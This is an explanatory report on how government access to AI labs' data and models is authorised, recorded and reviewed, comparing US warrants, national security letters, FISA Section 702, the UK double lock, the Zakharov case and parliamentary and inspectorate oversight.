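# Verifying state access to AI systems: courts, parliaments and the inspection of lab records

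## What state access is and who keeps a record of it

State access is any use by a government body of a private company's data, systems or models. The company is called the operator. Police and intelligence agencies have had such access to telephone networks for decades, and they now also have it to AI labs, the companies that train and run the most capable AI models. Some of this access follows a court order, some comes with a purchase contract or a voluntary agreement, and some happens in secret.

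If a government gets more access to an AI lab than the law allows, who else could find out depends on what the agency wanted and how it got access. Sometimes a judge could, or the user whose account the agents opened, or a reporter going through court files. Often nobody else could, because only the agency and the lab have any record, and both may have reasons or legal duties to keep quiet.

### What there is to reach inside an AI lab

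Conversations are the obvious target of state access. A chatbot company stores what its users type and upload and what the model sends back, along with users' names, addresses and payment details. About 800 million people were using OpenAI's ChatGPT when the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn (2025) wrote about the first publicly known federal warrant for its user data in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. The New York Times demanded 20 million private ChatGPT conversations in a civil lawsuit, which is not state access. Digital Watch's *New York Times lawsuit prompts OpenAI to strengthen privacy protections* mentions an earlier request for more than a billion.

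A lab also has things that no phone company has. The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them once can then run the model on other machines, without the lab. Labs also have unreleased models, which may be able to do things that no public model can. They also control the training and safeguard settings, which determine what a model will refuse to do. An agency could ask for a version with the safeguards off, or in principle press a lab to change how the public version behaves, so access can mean altering a system as well as reading from it.

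Finally, usage logs record who ran which model and when. An investigator may want them as evidence against a suspect, but anyone checking on the investigator would need the same logs.

### Four routes in

**By order.** Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, obtained the warrant that Pfefferkorn wrote about after an undercover agent chatted with the administrator of several child abuse sites. The administrator described how he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the responses. The warrant covered the account behind those prompts, including its other conversations and payment data. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Such orders are still rare but becoming more common. OpenAI counted 75 government requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for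 the next six months.

A state can also order a lab to hand over its own documents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes civil subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, for documents on security incidents and safeguards at the two labs.

A state can get access by contract, as a customer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that his company, which makes the Claude models, was the first frontier lab on the US government's classified networks. He lists intelligence analysis among the uses. In February 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War (the Pentagon) for classified work.

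Labs give governments some access voluntarily. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department. The deal reportedly covers versions with reduced or disabled safeguards (Engadget, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*). An executive order in June asked labs to open their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release.

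The framework for those reviews is confidential. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its GPT-6 Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has a key role in the programme and wants access to "all" models, but its deputy director did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

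The nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to enforce a request for information about the framework, and *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out its case. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the nonprofit asked four agencies for the participants' names, the terms, and the rules governing access to the models. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

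A voluntary arrangement can be less opaque. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with the labs, but Parliament at least has something in writing from one of the parties. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director told a parliamentary committee by letter that the institute had no access to Anthropic's latest model.

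In a direct access arrangement, the state takes data from a network without asking the operator each time. The Global Network Initiative's *Defining Direct Access* (2021) describes how a law may oblige the operator to let officials into its facilities, route traffic through a government installation, or install equipment that extracts data in bulk. It adds that some governments compromise networks without the operator's knowledge.

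The best-known example comes from the telephone company Vodafone, which published a disclosure report covering 29 countries in June 2014 (Ermert, 2014, *Vodafone and the number game*). In a small number of countries, Vodafone received no interception demands because the authorities already had "permanent access to customer communications via their own direct link" (quoted in IHRB's *Vodafone’s Transparency Report*). Alliance News' *Vodafone says some governments have direct access to communications* adds that the links also reached data stored in the network. Vodafone did not name the countries because it was concerned about retaliation against its staff. The disclosure is good evidence that some governments build direct links into phone networks, but it doesn't show that any government has one into an AI lab. Nothing about a lab's servers would make such a link impossible.

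### Reading a lab's data and using its models

Reading a lab's stored conversations and using its model are different kinds of state access, and different rules apply to each.

The main US statute on reading users' conversations is the Stored Communications Act, which governs when investigators can compel a provider to hand over customers' communications. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that both the prompts and the model's responses count as the contents of communications, so investigators need a warrant. US courts have treated a browser's exchange with a website as communication for over twenty years, even though, as with a model, there is no human at the other end.

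She also thinks the government agrees, since HSI's affidavit cited the Act, though she concedes the agent may simply have pasted in his usual template. The FBI also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok, but that warrant remains under seal and its legal basis is unknown. The warrant rule for chatbots therefore rests on a strong argument, what agencies have done so far, and company policy, which varies. OpenAI requires a warrant or equivalent for content, while xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions subpoenas and court orders alongside warrants.

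Surveillance law still binds an agency when it uses a model, but the rules specific to the model come mostly from a contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces some of the terms of one such contract, which allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" but bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

US agencies buy browsing histories and location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a language model can analyse such data at a scale that human analysts cannot. Bang and Gallagher describe this concern in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*. People whose phone location data is analysed this way may never have had an account with the lab. A rule about warrants for chatbot accounts does not protect them, and no lab will notify them.

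It can also be hard for outsiders to tell one kind of use from another. OpenAI's contract excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, unless they sign a new agreement. Six months later, the NSA had a key role in the testing programme to which OpenAI submitted Astra. These facts are consistent, because testing a model is different from using it on intelligence targets. But only a record of what the testers ran could show whether they went beyond testing.

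### Who holds the record

The table shows who would normally have a record under each route. It is based on how the routes work, and particular cases will differ.

| Route | Who normally holds a record | What the record covers |
|---|---|---|
| Order: warrant for user data | State, operator and a court | The court has the application and the warrant, often under seal at first; the agency and the lab have the data that changed hands |
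| Order: agency subpoena for company documents | State and operator; a court if the company fights it | The demand and the documents |
| Contract: model on a cloud that the lab runs | Both | Use of the model, as far as the lab's systems can see it |
| Contract: model on a classified network closed to the lab | State alone | Use of the model, if the agency logs it |
| Voluntary testing | Both | The handover of the model; the testers have the results |
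| Direct access through a permanent link | State alone | Individual searches and copies; the operator may know only that the link exists |
| Covert intrusion | State alone, or neither | Whatever the intruders chose to write down |

The two contract rows reflect a real disagreement. OpenAI runs its own safety systems in the Pentagon deployment and has security-cleared engineers involved, which it claims lets it "independently verify" that the department stays within the agreed limits. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has neither visibility into its models nor a kill switch once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

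Both companies had something to gain from their version. OpenAI was defending an unpopular deal. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and Newsday describes Anthropic's claim that it could not manipulate its deployed model as an attempt to debunk that label. Still, both technical claims are plausible, because a lab can log requests when it serves the model from its own systems but not when the model runs on a network the lab cannot enter.

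A court is the most useful third party in the table because its files can become public. Gizmodo's *DHS asks OpenAI to unmask user behind ChatGPT prompts* reports that Forbes found the ChatGPT warrant in newly unsealed court records in Maine. The user can also be a witness. Under a policy that took effect in January, OpenAI (2026) notifies users before it discloses their data, except in emergencies or where the law forbids it. A secrecy order bans the operator from disclosing a request, so the user can't be a witness while the order lasts.

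### What an access log is

Most of the records in question are access logs, which a computer system writes automatically, adding a line each time somebody connects to it or opens something. A typical line gives the account, the time, the machine the connection came from, the file or database, and the action (reading, copying, changing or deleting). If someone copied a set of model weights, for example, the line might show that account jsmith copied one file of 1.2 terabytes from workstation 31 at 02:14, and that the action was permitted.

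That line identifies only an account, and somebody else may have been using jsmith's password. It also doesn't include the reason for the copying or its legal basis. Those have to be looked up in another document, the lab's register of government requests. OpenAI's policy requires each request to name the responsible official, the accounts, the kinds of data and the period, so in principle someone could match each disclosure in the log to a request in the register. Matching the lab's records to the agency's, entry by entry, is called reconciliation.

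Labs also do not keep every record indefinitely. Under its policy, OpenAI will preserve user data for 90 days at an agency's request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. Without a request, it might not keep the data at all. That clause concerns user data, but labs largely decide for themselves how long to keep their internal access logs, unless a law or a contract sets a period.

A log covers only what passes through the system that writes it. Some of the equipment that the Global Network Initiative describes copies a whole stream of traffic without disturbing the original, so the operator's servers do not log the copying.

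### What a warrant proves

The ChatGPT warrant helps distinguish four terms that are easy to confuse. The first is authorisation, a decision to permit access before it happens. In this case, a judge approved HSI's application. Pfefferkorn thought the warrant was properly limited because it targeted one user and the affidavit gave good grounds for suspecting him.

Oversight is review by a body outside the agency. A congressional committee might ask HSI how often it seeks such warrants and what it does with the results, and be satisfied with the answers without opening the spreadsheet that OpenAI sent.

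An audit is a check of records against a standard, which here would be the warrant. An auditor would check whether the columns in the spreadsheet match the categories of data that the judge approved. OpenAI promises to provide only what the legal process specifies, and an audit could test that promise.

Verification goes further by establishing from evidence that an account of access is true and complete, without relying on the word of those who gave it. If the auditor finds that the spreadsheet matches the warrant, she knows that this handover was proper, but not that it was the only one. The warrant and the spreadsheet would look the same if an HSI agent had obtained a second file informally or had a login that nobody mentioned, though nothing suggests that this happened in the HSI case. To rule out such access, she would need reason to believe that the records are complete, meaning that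 they leave nothing out, and she cannot establish that from the records alone.

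## Approval by judges and ministers before access

Most legal systems require an agency to get approval before it reads private communications, but they differ in who gives the approval and how much that person gets to see. One way to compare them is to follow the same request through each. Suppose an agency wants to know what a particular person has been typing into a chatbot.

### Warrants, subpoenas and national security letters

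In an ordinary US criminal case, an investigator who wants data from a user's account writes a sworn statement, called an affidavit, explaining why the account probably holds evidence of a crime. A judge reads it and either signs the warrant or refuses. The company receives the warrant, which lists the account and the kinds of data to hand over, but it doesn't normally receive the affidavit. The company therefore has to take the agency's reasons on trust, while the judge who reviewed them doesn't usually see what the company sends.

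A subpoena requires less approval, since a prosecutor can issue one for a grand jury without asking a judge first, but it generally yields account details rather than conversations. The encrypted messaging service Signal received one in October 2026 and could supply only the account's creation time and last connection date, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Signal can't read its users' messages. An AI lab would struggle to protect conversations in the same way, because its model normally has to read a prompt to answer it, so the lab can only choose to delete conversations early.

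If the person might be a spy, the FBI can send a national security letter without a judge's approval. A senior FBI official signs it, and the records must be relevant to a national security investigation. These letters can obtain subscriber details, phone and internet transaction records, credit reports and bank records, but not the contents of messages. A letter to an AI lab might therefore reveal who owns the account, provided the lab counts as a communications provider under the relevant statute. The letter usually comes with a secrecy order, and only the FBI and the company see it unless the company goes to court. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, lists 8,865 letters for 2025, containing 29,203 separate requests.

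### Individual orders from the surveillance court

The FBI can apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) for permission to read a suspected spy's prompts. Congress created the court in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Chief Justice picks its eleven federal judges, and the court works mostly in secret.

The application resembles one for an ordinary warrant, but the agency has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or the agent of one, and that the target uses the account in question. The Attorney General approves the application before a judge reads it with only the government present. If the judge agrees, the company receives an order to help, and the target will probably never hear about it.

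The FISC issued 278 of these individual orders in 2025, covering an estimated 606 targets, of whom 49 were "U.S. persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents). The court sometimes refuses applications. In January 2025, it rejected an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor.

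### Section 702

If the person is a foreigner outside the United States, the agencies can skip the individual application. Section 702 of FISA, which dates from 2008, has the court approve a set of rules once a year and leaves the choice of targets to officials. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It describes the categories of intelligence they want, such as terrorism or foreign governments, and includes procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what comes in.
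2. A FISC judge checks the certification and procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and can approve them for up to a year.
3. The government sends directives to companies, ordering them to assist.
4. An NSA analyst picks the target and writes down why this is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have useful intelligence. The agency then gives the company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company hands over the communications.
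5. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's targeting decisions afterwards.

The judge sees the rules and reports of past violations, but no judge ever decides whether a particular account is a proper target. The company is given the account's identifier without the analyst's reasons for targeting it.

A practical reason for this arrangement is that the FISC's eleven judges could not read a sworn application for every Section 702 target. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The 2025 figure is more than 500 times the number of people under individual FISC orders.

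The FISC can also refuse approval at the yearly review. In February 2025 it rejected a new certification on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out a strict enough standard for information about Americans. The government rewrote the procedures, and the court approved the new version seven weeks later.

The most heated dispute is over searches of messages the agencies have already collected. When a foreign target writes to an American, the American's messages end up in the database, and analysts can search for that American without a warrant. The FBI made 7,413 such searches in the year to November 2025, by its own count. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) quotes Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, who argued the government's side before Congress, saying it would be a mistake to require a separate warrant to look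 at information the agencies already had. Reformers reply that the Fourth Amendment protects the American in the exchange, whoever the original target was.

A warrant rule would do nothing for a chatbot user in Berlin or Jakarta, because the proposals protect only Americans.

### Where Section 702 stands in December 2026

Surveillance under Section 702 continues even though the law has lapsed. The law was due to expire in April 2026, but Congress passed two short extensions that month while it argued about the warrant rule. On 11 June the House rejected a third extension by 198 votes to 218, and the law expired the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

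Collection continues under a transition clause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order or directive in force when the law lapsed stays in force until it expires. The FISC had approved the yearly certifications in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still obey their directives and are still protected from lawsuits when they do. They can challenge a directive before the FISC, which can hold them in contempt if they disobey an order to comply.

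The government still seems worried about the companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection. But he wanted a quick renewal so that internet companies would not start refusing to comply, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

Supporters want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to do so. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes senior Democrats pushing for a deal before the new Congress arrives. Senator Ron Wyden, the programme's best-known critic, is holding out for major reforms.

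If nothing passes by March, the government will generally need an individual FISC order for each target. The Congressional Research Service notes that in June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order to cover the gap. Depending on its terms, such an order could leave some of this surveillance without even the yearly court review.

### The secret ruling on search filters

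In its opinion of 17 March 2026, the FISC allowed the programme to continue but found fault with it. The opinion remains classified, so the public knows about it only from press reports and from members of Congress who have read it.

Analysts could open everything that a foreign target sent and received, then filter it to show only the messages exchanged with one American. The agencies had not treated this filtering as a search for that American, so analysts had been reaching Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications and records that the law has required since 2024. The court held that the filtering was a search and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, according to New York Times reporting relayed by IBTimes UK.

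The court had known about part of this since February 2025, when the Justice Department told it that an FBI tool, the "participants filter", had run searches that the bureau had not counted properly. The FBI switched the tool off in March 2025 and later restored it with changes, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. The 2026 ruling reportedly also covers filters at the CIA and NSA. The Justice Department is appealing, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report.

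The official compliance figures are nonetheless high. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) reports that staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.5%. The Justice Department's inspector general found 98.6% for the year to April 2025. The government claimed 98.9% in a fact sheet issued eight days after the secret ruling, but the fact sheet did not mention the ruling.

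These numbers are consistent with the court's findings, because a compliance rate is the share of recorded searches that followed the rules, and the filter searches were not recorded as searches. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece hostile to the programme, argues that unlogged searches could escape both the audits and the annual count. The FBI's published count fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The oversight board's staff think the 2024 reforms deterred unnecessary searches, which is plausible. But some of the fall may reflect searches that went unlogged, and some of the rise may come from better logging.

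In an older opinion, from April 2022, the FISC described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. This looked like a much bigger scandal than the filters, but it was also easier to measure, because the FBI's systems had logged the searches and reviewers could examine them. Nobody has published an equivalent number for the filters.

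The law gave the government 180 days to declassify the March opinion or publish a summary. That deadline passed on 13 September, and by early December the government had released neither. Congress is debating the renewal while the main recent evidence on how the programme works remains secret.

Language models will make it harder to say what counts as a search. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned a House subcommittee in June about AI analysis of Section 702 data (Guariglia 2026). If an analyst asks a model to summarise a foreign target's correspondence, the model also processes Americans' messages in it, but a log of search terms would show only the foreign target because nobody entered or selected an American's name.

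### Does Section 702 reach AI labs?

The government can send Section 702 directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". The original definition covered phone companies, email services and companies that store or process data for the public. The FISC then ruled that a certain kind of company did not meet this definition. The company's identity is classified, but press reports have described it as a data centre operator.

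Congress responded in 2024 by adding any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The new text exempts hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Read literally, it covers AI labs, whose servers store what users type, and the data centres that house those servers.

Supporters of the wider definition argue that surveillance law has to keep up with how people communicate. The Volokh Conspiracy calls the change necessary because the court's narrow ruling had excluded important intermediaries that emerged in recent years. The same reasoning applies to labs. If a foreign intelligence officer drafts plans with a chatbot, the conversation could be as useful as his email, and it would be odd for the law to cover only the email.

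Opponents object to the breadth of the new definition. Wyden warned in 2024 that the government could force almost anyone with access to a server or a router to help it spy. The Justice Department has assured the oversight board that it applies the definition only to the kind of service the court had excluded. If so, the change may matter little to the labs. But a future administration could drop this practice without changing the statute. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition, according to the Congressional Research Service.

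Pfefferkorn's reading of the Stored Communications Act supports treating a conversation with a machine as a "communication", though there is also a legal argument that it isn't one. Her reading protects users in criminal cases, but it may weaken protection for foreigners abroad, because it makes a lab look more like the companies that Section 702 was written for.

The data centre case is more worrying for verifying state access, because many labs run their models on other companies' premises. A directive to the data centre's operator could, in principle, let an agency copy data, without the lab's knowledge, from equipment the lab uses. Encryption might make the copy useless, but the directive would still not appear in the lab's register of government requests.

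Section 702 permits the collection of foreign intelligence only by targeting foreigners abroad. Copying model weights or removing a model's safeguards doesn't seem to fit that description, so an agency that wanted to do either would probably need a different legal basis or the lab's agreement. For access to conversations, outsiders can't tell how the government reads the definition in practice, because it doesn't publish a list of the companies that receive directives.

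### The British double lock

In the United Kingdom, the request for the chatbot conversations would go to a minister first. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants the contents of someone's communications applies to a Secretary of State, usually the Home or Foreign Secretary. The minister must conclude that the warrant is necessary, for example for national security, and that the intrusion is proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect, an arrangement known as the "double lock".

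The minister and the commissioner both see the agency's case for the particular warrant, which is more than a FISC judge sees of a Section 702 target. The company sees the warrant, or only the part that concerns it, and has to help carry it out. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant alone, but a commissioner must review it within three working days, and the warrant lapses if the commissioner refuses to approve it. The double lock also applies to notices that order a company to build or keep a technical capability, such as the one Apple received in 2025.

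Critics have long doubted that the second lock, the commissioner's review of the minister's conclusions, is an effective check. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, the test that British courts use for government decisions generally. On a weak reading of that test, the commissioner decides only whether a reasonable minister could have signed, not whether signing was right. Defenders point out that the Act also requires commissioners to look closely enough to protect privacy properly.

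The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, has reported only a small number of refusals each year, against several thousand approvals. Without reading the applications, it is impossible to tell from this rate whether judges review them carefully or approve whatever they receive. Officials who expect a judge to read their application will probably write a better one, and agencies withdraw or rewrite some requests before a judge formally refuses them.

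### Russia, and why an operator should see the order

Roman Zakharov, the editor-in-chief of a publishing company, took a complaint about phone interception in Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. Russian law at the time generally required the police and the security service, the FSB, to get a judge's order before intercepting a phone call. But it also required phone companies to install equipment, known as SORM, that let the FSB intercept calls directly.

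In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's system for intercepting phone calls violated the right to private life, even though Zakharov could not prove that anybody had listened to his calls. Part of the problem was that Russian judges often did not receive the material behind a request and did not properly test whether there was a reasonable suspicion against the person or whether the interception was necessary. Some orders covered all calls in an area instead of naming a person or a phone number.

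The officers also did not have to show the order to the phone company. The European Court called showing it one of the important safeguards against abuse. A phone company is in no position to second-guess a judge, but a clerk there can check that an order exists, covers this number and hasn't expired. An officer who has no order then has to forge one or talk the company into breaking the law, and in either case somebody outside the agency knows that an interception took place.

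Russia required a judge's approval before an interception, but with SORM an officer could start listening without it. The rules also barred the equipment from logging interceptions, so inspectors had no record to check later. The Court concluded that supervisors could not discover interceptions made without a judge's approval.

Section 702 keeps some of this safeguard, because a company at least receives a directive and a list of identifiers. But the company can't check a court order for each identifier, because there are no individual orders. When an agency runs an AI model on a classified network that the lab can't enter, nobody at the lab can ask to see any legal document.

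Six years later the same court set out standards for bulk interception, in which an agency copies whole streams of internet traffic and searches them afterwards. *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) grew out of Edward Snowden's disclosures about British and American surveillance. The judges did not ban the practice. They required what they called "end-to-end safeguards":

- a body independent of the government must approve the operation at the outset, although it doesn't have to be a court;
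- the agency must assess whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate at each stage, from the first copying to an analyst's reading of a message;
- independent supervisors must be able to check the operation while it runs and after it ends.

The United Kingdom's old law failed this test. A minister approved the bulk warrants without an independent check, and the applications did not describe the categories of search terms analysts would use. Analysts could also use search terms linked to identifiable people without prior internal approval. The double lock, which Parliament later adopted, addresses the first of these failures.

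The judgment does not bind the United States, and ODNI maintains that Section 702 is not bulk collection, because analysts choose each target individually. Still, the filter ruling suggests that the stage-by-stage approach is sensible, because the FISC had approved the collection and the search rules, and the problem arose later, when an analyst narrowed the results.

The table compares what each party sees when an agency follows the rules.

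| System | Who approves beforehand | What the approver sees | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal warrant | A judge | A sworn statement about one account | The warrant |
| US national security letter | A senior FBI official | The FBI's own reasons | The letter |
| US individual FISC order | The Attorney General, then a judge | A sworn application about one target | An order to assist |
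| US Section 702 | A judge, once a year | Rules, categories of intelligence and reports of past violations | A directive, then account identifiers |
| UK targeted warrant | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | The case for this warrant | All or part of the warrant |
| Russia, as of *Zakharov* | A judge | A request, often without the supporting material | Nothing |

### A judge who hears only one side

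Prior approval lets a judge stop improper access before anyone reads the messages, whereas a later inspection can only detect it. Agencies also have to write down their reasons, and they may drop requests they would be embarrassed to justify.

The main objection is that the judge depends on the agency for information. In an ordinary trial, the defence looks for weaknesses in the prosecution's case. Nobody does this when an agency applies for secret surveillance, so the judge's decision can only be as good as the application.

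In the most famous failure, FISC judges approved four successive FBI applications for orders against Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found seventeen significant errors and omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email. The Western Journal notes that the department conceded two of the four orders were invalid.

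When the inspector general checked the supporting files for other FISA applications in 2020, he found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25 that he could review, so the apparent problems were not limited to that unusually political investigation. The department later judged nearly all of these errors immaterial. That is partly reassuring, but the court had still been relying on applications whose facts nobody had checked very well.

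Locke Step argues that the Page affair shows that warrants help, although opponents of a warrant rule for Section 702 searches cite it to show the opposite. Prior approval did not prevent the FBI's errors, but the inspector general could find and count them because the FBI had put its claims in sworn documents. A Section 702 search leaves only a log entry that nobody swears to.

Congress has tried to make up for the lack of an opposing party by letting the FISC appoint an outside advocate, called an amicus curiae, to argue for privacy or explain the technology. At least one amicus has changed the rules for Section 702, which allows agencies to use the collected data to vet foreigners who want to enter the country. The amicus warned that this vetting could expose the identities of Americans, and the court then limited what the NSA may pass on. The Volokh Conspiracy criticizes these limits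 as possibly excessive, which suggests that they have some effect.

Unlike a defence lawyer, an amicus has no client who could point out factual errors, and the court decides when to appoint one. An amicus is most useful when the dispute is about a rule, as with the yearly Section 702 procedures, and would have had a harder time spotting the doctored email in the Page case.

To guard against factual errors, the 2024 reforms rely on the agencies' candour and on penalties for lying. Every application must now include any information that might clear the target and a certification that the application is accurate and complete. Court staff attorneys must review applications for individual surveillance orders. An official who deliberately misleads the court faces suspension without pay or dismissal.

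Defendants could in theory challenge the surveillance afterwards. Prosecutors who want to use FISA material in a criminal case have to notify the defendant, who can ask the judge to exclude it. But they rarely give notice. They did so in six cases in 2025, and ODNI reports that none of the notices from 2023 to 2025 involved information from Section 702. No defendant in those three years therefore received the notice needed to contest that programme, which had hundreds of thousands of targets.

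The agencies must tell the FISC about every violation that they or their reviewers identify, and the court can order them to delete data or change their procedures. This duty has produced results, including the Justice Department's disclosure of the participants filter in February 2025. But it covers only violations that someone has recognised. While the FBI did not regard filtering as a search, it had nothing to report, and the judges had no independent way to find out about the filtering.

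## Review by parliaments, inspectors and tribunals after access

Reviewers who examine state access after it has happened have more ways to investigate than a surveillance judge does, at least on paper. Depending on the country, they can summon officials, search an agency's databases or hear complaints from people who think an agency watched them. But while an agency has to go to a judge to get a warrant, it may tell nobody when it has overstepped, which leaves reviewers to find the improper access themselves.

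### The American intelligence committees

The US Senate and House each set up an intelligence committee in the 1970s after investigations into spying on Americans. By law the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. They also draft the bill that authorises the agencies' spending, which probably gives them more leverage over the agencies than subpoenas do.

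When vital interests are at stake, the US president can limit briefings on covert action to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. In practice, they can't discuss what they hear with colleagues or staff.

In July 2003, the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller and a few others about the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme. Rockefeller told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and could not evaluate the programme without consulting people who were. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the Senate Intelligence Committee's secure area. The programme continued for more than two years before the New York Times revealed it. Critics argued that it was not legally a covert action, so the White House should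 have briefed the full intelligence committees.

A full committee with its own investigators can do much better, but it may still have to read the agency's records on the agency's terms. When Senate staff investigated the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects, the CIA made them work in a building it had leased, on computers it supplied. In 2010 the staff noticed that some documents were missing. CIA personnel had removed more than 900 documents or pages. The staff could tell because they had seen the documents before, but they would not have noticed the absence of a document that the CIA had never loaded. The CIA's inspector general later found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the staff's part of the network.

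The committees' reach also depends on which agency has access. The NSA answers to them, but the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation answers mainly to other committees.

### The Intelligence and Security Committee in London

Britain has one committee for both Houses of Parliament, the Intelligence and Security Committee. Parliament appoints its nine members from the prime minister's nominees. The committee can require the intelligence agencies to hand over information, but a minister can veto this for sensitive material.

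The committee can insist on examining a particular operation only if the prime minister agrees that the operation is over and is of significant national interest. Otherwise it can examine one only if the government asks it to or an agency volunteers the information. If GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, were now collecting conversations from a chatbot company, the committee could ask about policy on such collection but could not demand details of the operation.

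The prime minister also sees the committee's reports before publication and can have passages removed. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and it was published in July 2020.

The Intelligence and Security Committee has complained about its resources for years. Its staff have belonged to the Cabinet Office, which is part of the government it oversees. In a December 2025 press notice, the committee welcomed "first signs of action" on what it called the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resourcing and remit (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). Between July 2023 and March 2025 it published two inquiry reports and an annual report, and worked on two bills. It also had an inquiry under way on cloud technologies, probably the closest it has come to the subject of state data on private companies' computers.

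### What ministers answer for

In Britain the Home Secretary answers to Parliament for MI5, the domestic security service, and the Foreign Secretary answers for MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and GCHQ. They take questions on the law, budgets and publicly known failures. They normally neither confirm nor deny claims about operations, and an ordinary member of Parliament has no way to make them say more.

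After consulting the surveillance watchdog, the prime minister can also withhold passages of its annual report from Parliament if they would harm national security. Starmer (2025) presented the report for 2024 on 16 December 2025, nearly a year after the period it covers had ended.

Even a candid minister can tell Parliament only what the agency has told her. Cooper (2025), then Home Secretary, reported to the Commons in July 2025 that MI5 had given false evidence to the High Court. She had first told the House in February, after hearing about it from MI5, which had found out only because a BBC journalist had a recording.

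The minister accountable for an agency also signs its warrants. If she closely examines how the agency handles what it collects, she may find that she approved something unlawful.

### Inspectors with their own way into the systems

Norway's parliament leaves inspection to a separate body, the EOS Committee, named after the Norwegian words for intelligence, surveillance and security. Parliament elects its seven members, who can't be sitting members of parliament. They visit the services, choose what to look at and search the computer systems. Their remit covers intelligence work by any public body, so it could include a Norwegian institute that tested AI models and quietly passed users' data to the security service.

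The committee generally criticises instead of giving orders, although it can ask a court in Oslo to stop unlawful bulk collection of internet traffic. It doesn't normally see some especially sensitive foreign intelligence material, such as the identities of human sources.

In the Netherlands, the CTIVD reviews the civilian and military intelligence services and has direct access to their systems. Its staff can open records without requesting them, so nobody can edit the files first. Its complaints department can issue binding decisions. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the department ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets they had kept too long. A temporary law of 2024 gave the CTIVD binding powers over some cyber operations while they are running, in exchange for looser prior approval requirements.

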